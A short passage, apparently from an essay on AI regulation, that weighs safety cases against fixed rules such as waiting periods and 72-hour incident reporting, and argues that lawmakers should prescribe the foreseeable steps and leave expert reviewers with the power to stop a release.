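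Westover's objection is strongest against using safety cases as the only control. Companies and reviewers may accept a weak argument for a dangerous model because rejecting it is so expensive, even though an honest reviewer should reject it and stop the release. Fixed rules are less exposed to this pressure, since an inspector can easily check whether a company waited 60 days or reported an incident within 72 hours. But a company could meet every deadline and still release a model with a fault nobody had thought to test for.

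Lawmakers can therefore prescribe the parts of the work they can foresee: who may inspect a model, how long a developer must wait, when it must report an incident, and which protections apply while a test result remains unclear. The safety of an unfamiliar model still has to be argued case by case, and reviewers need the expertise to find flaws in the arguments and the legal power to stop the release.
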